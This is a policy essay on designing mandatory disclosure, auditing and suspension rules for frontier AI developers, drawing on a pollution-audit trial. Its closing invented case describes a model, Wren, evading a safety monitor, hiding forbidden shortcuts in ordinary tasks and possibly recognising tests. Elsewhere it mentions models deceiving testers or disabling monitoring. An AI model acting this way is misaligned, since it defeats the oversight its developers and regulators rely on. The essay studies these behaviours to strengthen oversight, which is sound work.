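Independent checking is more feasible, though not all of Gujarat's methods would transfer. A central fund to pay assessors would be fairly easy to set up, and it would go further than OpenAI's unpaid assessments, in which the company still picks the assessors. Random assignment would be harder because it needs a large pool of auditors. The trial used 42 audit firms in its first year, far more than the groups that can now examine a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator inside an AI company would.

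A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests and compare the results. Basing the evaluator's pay on how closely the results match would be riskier. In Gujarat, the re-check was treated as correct, and auditors earned less the further their readings were from it. If an AI evaluator noticed that a model was deceiving its testers and the second team missed it, the better evaluator would look less accurate and lose money. Evaluators would then have a reason to report what they expected others to find, at least until the field has more reliable tests.

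Someone must also be able to act on the information. A diner who sees a bad grade can eat elsewhere, but most people endangered by a frontier model have no such choice. Regulators can act too, and Gujarat's had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Of the authorities now overseeing AI developers, the European Commission has the most similar powers, but it has yet to restrict a model. The trial also suggests that reserving penalties for the most extreme cases would be a mistake, because developers with moderately poor practices would then have little reason to improve.

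The last condition, a known way to reduce the harm, raises the greatest difficulty. Duflo and colleagues expected a plant to clean up only if an honest report would cost it more than reducing its pollution. Let q be the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, F the size of the penalty, and c the cost of reducing the harm. The plant then has a financial reason to act if

q × F > c

As a made-up example, suppose the penalty for polluting is 100 and honest audits raise the chance of paying it from 10% to 50%. The expected penalty rises from 10 to 50, so a filter that costs 30 becomes worth buying. But if the plant can only pollute less by stopping production, at a cost of 200, it will keep polluting even if it is certain to pay the penalty.

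The plants in Gujarat had affordable ways to cut pollution. About 40% already had scrubbers, which remove pollutants from exhaust gases, and others had filters. In the year before the trial, the regulator had ordered more than 40% of the plants to install equipment. Scrubbers and filters clean air, and most of the measured improvement was in water, but there are also established ways to treat waste water.

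AI developers can afford to fix some dangers. For example, they can correct a network setting that lets agents reach the internet, restrict who can copy a model's weights, or give on-call staff the authority to stop a test. Honest audits could change conduct here much as they did in Gujarat, because it would usually be cheaper for a developer to fix the problem than to defend leaving it unfixed.

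A textile plant that exceeds its pollution limit can install equipment, such as a filter, and stay open. Developers have no proven equivalent for a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. If further training fails, they can only delay or withdraw the model, which may cost them far more than a fine. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had no comparable fix. When no fix exists, an honest audit is more valuable to the public, but the developer also has more to gain by avoiding one.

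## What a mandatory disclosure regime should contain

A developer that finds a fault it can't fix has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. A disclosure law therefore has to make hiding such a fault riskier than reporting it, and get the facts to someone who can act before the fault does harm. Researchers have proposed most of the parts of such a law, but they disagree about several of them, and some would be expensive.

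### Risk reports or safety cases

Legislators first have to choose the main document developers must disclose. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that a developer compile a report of all the significant evidence about its current and near-future catastrophic risk. The report would include broken commitments, incidents, interviews with employees, and risks the developer lacks the evidence to rule out. The developer wouldn't have to state how large the risk is, whereas in a safety case it has to conclude that a system is safe enough.

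Redwood Research doubts that companies will write sound safety cases for the worst risks. It also worries that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't, especially if they expect the company to go ahead whatever they find. Because specialists disagree widely about the danger, it thinks a collection of evidence would help outsiders more than one side's argument.

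The argument for requiring safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the developer. Evidence about the most serious risks is thin, and a developer can avoid looking for more. A developer writing a risk report may then find no compelling evidence of danger, which can seem to justify continuing. If the same developer had to write a safety case, the lack of evidence would seem to be a reason to stop, because the developer could not show that the model was safe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety case for every major release.

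Redwood Research accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, but it expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that these would alarm anybody enough to prompt strong action. That prediction is fair if nobody can stop the developer. It is less convincing if the law makes a failed safety case grounds for an order to stop, because the failure then has a consequence even if the public ignores it.

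A good law would require both risk reports and safety cases. Every large developer would regularly publish a risk report, and a developer that wanted to use or release a model with a dangerous ability would add a safety case for that specific use, with a written critique by the auditor. Redwood Research suggests including an attempted safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. The drawbacks are that developers would have to write a second document and that a polished but weak safety case might reassure people.

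Redwood Research is sympathetic to delaying the full version of its proposal until AI speeds up research substantially, for example by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. METR measured something slightly different, but its estimate for Anthropic suggests that at least one company may already be near that point, so there is little reason left to wait.

### Who should receive the information

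*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a developer builds its models, such as architecture, computing power and training plans. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive those of other companies.

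In cybersecurity, for example, the list of hardware used in training would go only to the government. A report that a model had discovered a new software flaw would also go to rival developers and experts, who could check whether their own models can do the same.

The division protects most trade secrets, but Kolt and colleagues concede that the line isn't always clear. A better alignment technique may both reduce risk and make a model more useful, so a developer could reasonably call it either a safeguard or a commercial secret. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which also employed two co-authors, and a leading developer stands to benefit from a broad definition of commercial secrets. A regulator should therefore decide the doubtful cases.

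The public has only a small role in this scheme and needs a larger one, because readers outside government can notice contradictions that officials have missed or chosen to ignore, as the Midas Project did in California.

### Seven reports

A regime could require seven kinds of report. The regulator and the auditor would receive each one in full, and the public would receive a redacted version or a summary.

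| Report | Deadline | Who checks it | What the public version may omit | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Before sensitive internal use, and 30 days before release | Government testers, using the model without its safeguards | Test questions, hazardous details, training methods | No release without strong safeguards, and no publication of the weights |
| Safeguards | With the capabilities report, and after any major change | Outside testers who try to defeat them | Attacks that still work | Narrower access until the safeguards pass a new test |
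| Internal use | Every 90 days, and before any significant change | The auditor, using internal systems and records | Computing budgets, research methods | Human review of the model's work, or loss of access to sensitive systems |
| Incidents and near misses | First notice within 24 hours, full report within three days | The auditor, who samples security alerts | Unrepaired flaws, private data about victims | A halt to similar work until the developer has contained the problem |
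| Security | Yearly, and after any major change | Specialists who attempt to break in | Most technical details | A deadline for repairs, with no stronger model on the affected systems until then |
| Departures from the safety framework | 30 days before a planned change, or three days after discovering a breach | The auditor | Very little | Return to the old rule, and a penalty for a breach |
| Decisions to proceed despite doubt | Before the activity starts | The auditor, using messages and interviews | Trade secrets, names of junior staff | Conditions or a suspension |

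These deadlines are debatable. The 30-day wait before release would give outsiders time to object, which SB 53 does not, but it would also cost the developer a month of sales and delay useful improvements for customers, including better defences. A shorter wait would be reasonable for a minor update to a model that has already passed.

### Capabilities and safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test each model twice, with and without its safeguards. The paper comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The first test, on a version that refuses nothing, estimates how much harm someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. The second measures how often the version that customers use helps with a dangerous request. Together the results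 suggest what to do:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, perhaps even for anyone to download | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Restricted access only, with strong protection against theft | No release until the safeguards improve |

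Bowen and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests in four models from 2024. They estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, then tested compliance by rewriting some of these as open requests and keeping the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. If the acceptable limit for knowledge were 60%, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, while OpenAI could offer o1 under restrictions. If the limit were 80%, both models would pass, and GPT-4o's poor safeguards would matter mainly as a warning for its successors.

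The same scores can support opposite decisions depending on where the developer sets its limit, so the developer should have to report the limit and the reasons for it, and fix both before seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues tested old models with a small sample and offer the numbers only as an illustration. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to use questions that looked harmless. They want a law that gives government testers access to such versions.

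Their proposal also exposes a weakness in relying on safety cases alone. A developer that can show its model lacks a dangerous ability could stop testing there, because that is enough for a safety case. If its safeguards were poor, nobody would find out until it built a model that needed them.

A version that refuses nothing is dangerous, and a developer that doesn't already have one would have to create it for the test. Strict security reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. The bigger limitation is that the two tests are designed to address misuse by people. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests provide little evidence about a model that deceives its developer. Reports on internal use therefore need different evidence.

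### Models used inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes 15 questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The questions apply to any model that does "privileged" work, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can also use it. This scope is better than one limited to unreleased models, because releasing a model doesn't reduce its access to sensitive systems.

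If 15 questions are too many, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to it?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The short list leaves out the full list's question about how the developer has tried to defeat its own safeguards. Without it, a developer could truthfully say that it monitors every action a model takes and not mention that the model can evade the monitor. A mandatory regime should add this question to the four on the short list, and an outsider should repeat some of the tests. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

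Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They discuss treating a change as significant if it undermines the last safety case, and they would also require a report on any new privileged use. A developer whose risks had barely changed could mostly confirm its last report, which would limit the burden. But a developer would have an incentive to call every change minor, so the auditor should check a sample of the changes it chose not to report.

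Publishing some of this information could also do harm. If one company announced that it had shifted much of its computing power to automated research, rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such figures to regulators and publishing only rough summaries. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record, but a record deters lying only if someone is likely to check it.

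### Incidents and security

SB 53 does not require developers to report most events that cause no injury. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, which a regulator must know about to intervene before harm occurs. A developer should have to report whenever a model escapes its isolation, enters a system without permission, disables or evades monitoring, or falsifies records, whether or not anyone is harmed. The 24-hour deadline should run from when any employee knows the basic facts, because otherwise a company could postpone it by not telling its managers.

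If outsiders are affected, the developer should warn them at the same time as it warns the regulator. It should also publish a summary within 30 days, and name itself if outsiders were affected or if it has not fixed the fault. Rivals and independent experts should receive a technical account sooner, without the company's name. Kolt and colleagues suggest such anonymous reports to protect reputations, though they admit that readers may guess the source. Readers will often be able to do so because there are only about ten leading developers.

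A broad definition of a reportable incident would produce many reports. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the number of lost-control incidents that OpenAI disclosed to California, the regulator would receive about 15 a week. Most would be minor, and a small office might overlook an important one. A short standard form would help officials sort the reports, but the regulator should require them only if it has the resources to read them.

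Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting developers from liability arising from reporting. That protection should be narrow. A prompt report should not itself lead to a fine, but people harmed by the incident should still be able to sue over the conduct that caused it.

Security reports need more secrecy. Kolt and colleagues would let rivals and vetted experts see descriptions of access controls and encryption. That access seems too broad for the systems that hold a model's weights, because each extra copy of the description could help a thief. The public needs to know only whether specialists broke in, how serious the weakness was, and whether the developer fixed it on time.

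### Departures and doubtful decisions

A developer should have to announce any weakening of its safety framework before the change takes effect. SB 53 allows the announcement to come up to 30 days afterward. The developer should also have to register its interpretation of any unclear clause with the regulator in advance, which could prevent disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The most revealing document may be the record of a decision to continue despite doubt. It should state the evidence on each side, who objected, who made the decision, what would change their minds, and whether competition influenced them. Kierans and colleagues, who studied the nuclear industry, recommend recording such trade-offs. They cite research which found that in Japan, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

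Employees may stop writing down their doubts if they expect the regulator or a court to read them. The law can discourage this by forbidding the activity until the record exists and by letting the auditor interview the people involved. If the auditor finds a staff objection that the record omits, the developer has made a false statement. Even so, some people will be more guarded in internal discussions, which could make the company's decisions worse.

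### Contesting a redaction

The developer should give a reason for each redaction and describe the kind of information removed. The regulator and the auditor should each hold an unredacted copy, so that the developer can't quietly alter the original. Redwood Research adds that companies should follow a published redaction policy, and that outside reviewers should comment both on whether a redaction follows the policy and on whether it hides important evidence of risk. The second check matters because a company could follow a bad policy and still mislead its readers.

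METR can publicly object to Anthropic's redactions, but nobody can overrule the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration. An arbitrator with technical advisers could decide within ten working days whether the public's need for a redacted passage outweighs the harm of publishing it. The passage should stay hidden until then, because publication is irreversible. This gives the developer up to ten working days of secrecy even when its claim is weak, so notice of the dispute should appear immediately.

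Each redaction should also expire after two years unless the developer justifies it again. If the arbitrator upholds a redaction, the auditor should confirm that the remaining text gives a fair picture. Otherwise a developer could follow every rule on individual passages and still publish a misleading report.

### Auditors and staff

The regulator should assign auditors from an accredited list and pay them from a levy on developers, as in the Gujarat trial. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more. Auditing ten developers once a year would then cost at least $10 million. Continuous audits at the highest levels could cost several million dollars a year per company.

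A central fund would also make auditors less dependent on individual developers. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, which is most of the market. If the money comes from a fund, no single developer can take its fees elsewhere.

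Developers will object to sharing secrets with auditors they didn't choose, so they should be able to reject an auditor for a proven conflict of interest or security problem, but not for having criticised them. An assigned auditor may also not know the company's systems, so appointments should last several years.

Strict independence rules make it harder to find reviewers while there are so few specialists. Redwood Research suggests that reviewers might have to promise not to accept pay from any AI company for five years, which would deter many qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let its recent employees do narrow technical work under supervision. This second approach is more practical for now, provided the audit report names those employees and their former employer.

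Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors sometimes do, when a developer refuses access without a good reason. For example, an auditor who asked for a week of monitoring records and didn't get them would report that the developer had not shown that its monitoring worked that week.

Employees and contractors should be free to speak to the regulator or auditor without telling the company, and no confidentiality agreement should prevent it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some American whistleblower laws only let an employee sue over retaliation, while others also offer a financial reward. A reward makes sense because an employee who reports a fault may lose a career in a very small industry. The reward should not depend on the company being fined, since the most important warning may concern a danger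 that involves no rule violation. Rewards will attract some weak claims that investigators will have to spend time on.

### False statements and liability

A company that makes an honest mistake and corrects it quickly should face no penalty. For a knowing or reckless falsehood, the earlier reasoning about polluting plants and penalties applies again, with the cost of the delay after an honest report (D) in place of the cost of cleaning up. If q is now the chance that someone exposes a lie, and F is still the penalty, honesty is the cheaper choice when

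q × F > D

Suppose the delay would cost a developer with a turnover of $20 billion about $400 million. The EU's maximum fine for such a company, $600 million, would deter lying only if the chance of being caught were above two in three, which is far higher than most regulators could achieve. If the penalty were 10% of turnover, a chance above one in five would be enough.

The regulator can also lower D by responding to an honest report with narrow restrictions instead of a complete stop. If the narrower response cost the developer $100 million, the EU-sized penalty would be enough if concealment had a one-in-six chance of being exposed. The drawback is that a faulty model stays in partial use.

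The formula also shows why the law must require particular tests, because a developer can't lie about a fault it never looked for. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report bad results may deter companies from testing rigorously. The law should therefore set a minimum programme of tests and make the developer list the ones it skipped.

Kierans and colleagues want courts to use the records too. American judges can find that a company acted unreasonably even if its whole industry did the same. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owners were liable for lacking a working radio, although few boats carried one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored its own test results might be negligent, while good records would help a careful developer defend itself. Kierans and colleagues admit that a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm.

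Their more contentious proposal is to cap the liability of developers that earn a safety certificate. It is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A cap would encourage developers to seek certification and make their legal costs more predictable, but victims or taxpayers would bear any costs above it. A cap would be premature for AI, because a certificate based on today's tests could limit the liability of a developer that has good paperwork but a dangerous model.

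### Powers to delay or restrict a model

Kierans and colleagues would give an independent safety board inside each company the authority to halt development. Such a board could act within hours, but its members would still depend on the company. The regulator therefore needs powers of its own, in three steps:

1. It can impose conditions on a model's use after any credible report of a serious fault.
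2. It can suspend the affected uses for 14 days while it investigates, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.
3. It can extend the suspension for renewable periods of 90 days if the developer can't make an adequate safety case.

The most contested choice in the design is to shift the burden of proof to the developer at the third step. A regulator that had to prove danger would often lose, because the science needed to prove it is missing and the developer holds the evidence. But requiring the developer to prove safety may keep a harmless model out of use for months, and a foreign competitor may overtake its developer. A fast appeal to a court would limit the damage from a mistaken order, though judges would also lack agreed tests.

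The burden should therefore shift only for uses that could contribute to a catastrophe, because a model that can't safely write training code may still be able to draft a press release safely.

### An invented case

Larkfield, an imaginary developer, uses an unreleased model called Wren to write some of the code that trains its successor. A second model monitors Wren's reasoning and actions. In 120 tests, Larkfield's staff tell Wren to make a small forbidden change without being noticed, and it evades the monitor in 18 of them (15%). More worryingly, Wren hides a forbidden shortcut in three of 400 ordinary tasks without being told to.

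Three cases in 400 is 0.75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.2%. If Wren does 20,000 similar tasks a week, that would mean roughly 30 to 440 hidden violations a week. The real number could also be lower, if the test tasks were unusually likely to elicit violations.

After Larkfield trains Wren further, evasion in the first test falls from 18 to 7 out of 120. But the staff can't tell whether Wren has become more obedient or has learned to recognise the test, and they have no proven remedy.

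Larkfield's deadlines run from the first confirmed evasion, before the extra training.

| Recipient | What it receives | Deadline | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's safety board | All results | The same day | Halt Wren |
| Regulator | A first notice, then full results and a list of the systems Wren can reach | 24 hours, then day 3 | Restrict or suspend Wren, and send its own testers |
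| Auditor | Transcripts, monitoring records and access to Wren and the staff | Day 3 | Repeat the tests, interview staff and contest redactions |
| Other developers and vetted experts | A description of the behaviour and the test, without Larkfield's name | Day 14 | Test other models and suggest remedies |
| The public | Evasion rates, test conditions, restrictions on Wren and marked redactions | Day 30 | Question Larkfield and compare its later claims with the summary |

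On day 1, the safety board cuts Wren off from the training code. Managers want to restore its access because the successor is already late. On day 4, they record their reasons and the objection of a researcher who thinks the monitor is no longer reliable. The regulator reads both and, on day 5, suspends the use of Wren for writing training code, monitoring other models and safety research. Wren may still write code for ordinary products if a person checks it.

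The auditor repeats the first test on the original version of Wren and finds 21 evasions in 120, close enough to Larkfield's 18 that chance could explain the difference. The auditor then asks what Wren has already done. It has made 5,000 changes to the successor's training code, and human experts have reviewed 40% of them. Checking the other 3,000 at half an hour each would take 1,500 hours, or almost two weeks for 20 people. Larkfield can do this only because it recorded which changes a person had reviewed.

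On day 17 Larkfield submits a safety case for restoring Wren's access, based on the fall in evasions after the extra training. The auditor points out that Wren may have recognised the test, and that Larkfield has no evidence to rule this out. On day 19, when the first suspension expires, the regulator extends it by 90 days.

Larkfield wants the description of how Wren evaded the monitor removed from the public summary. The auditor agrees, since other models might learn the method from the published text. Larkfield also wants to remove the figure of three in 400, calling it commercially sensitive. The auditor objects, and the arbitrator orders Larkfield to publish the figure because knowing it wouldn't help anyone build a model.

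Larkfield might have said nothing. Under SB 53, it could argue that most of the evidence didn't count as an incident because it came from a test designed to provoke deception. Under the stricter regime, the researcher who objected could report directly to the regulator, and the auditor might find the evasions in a routine sample of test records. Neither would be certain to expose the lie, so the penalty would still matter.

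After the 90 days, Larkfield may still have no remedy. The regulator could renew the order, which would cost Larkfield more each month, or let Wren write training code if an expert reviews every change. At half an hour per change, that review might use up most of the time Wren saves, and a tired reviewer could miss a well-hidden fault.

The suspension would also put Larkfield at a disadvantage to any rival whose model had the same fault but whose staff hadn't looked for it. The notice on day 14 should therefore require other developers to run the same test and report the results to the regulator within 30 days.
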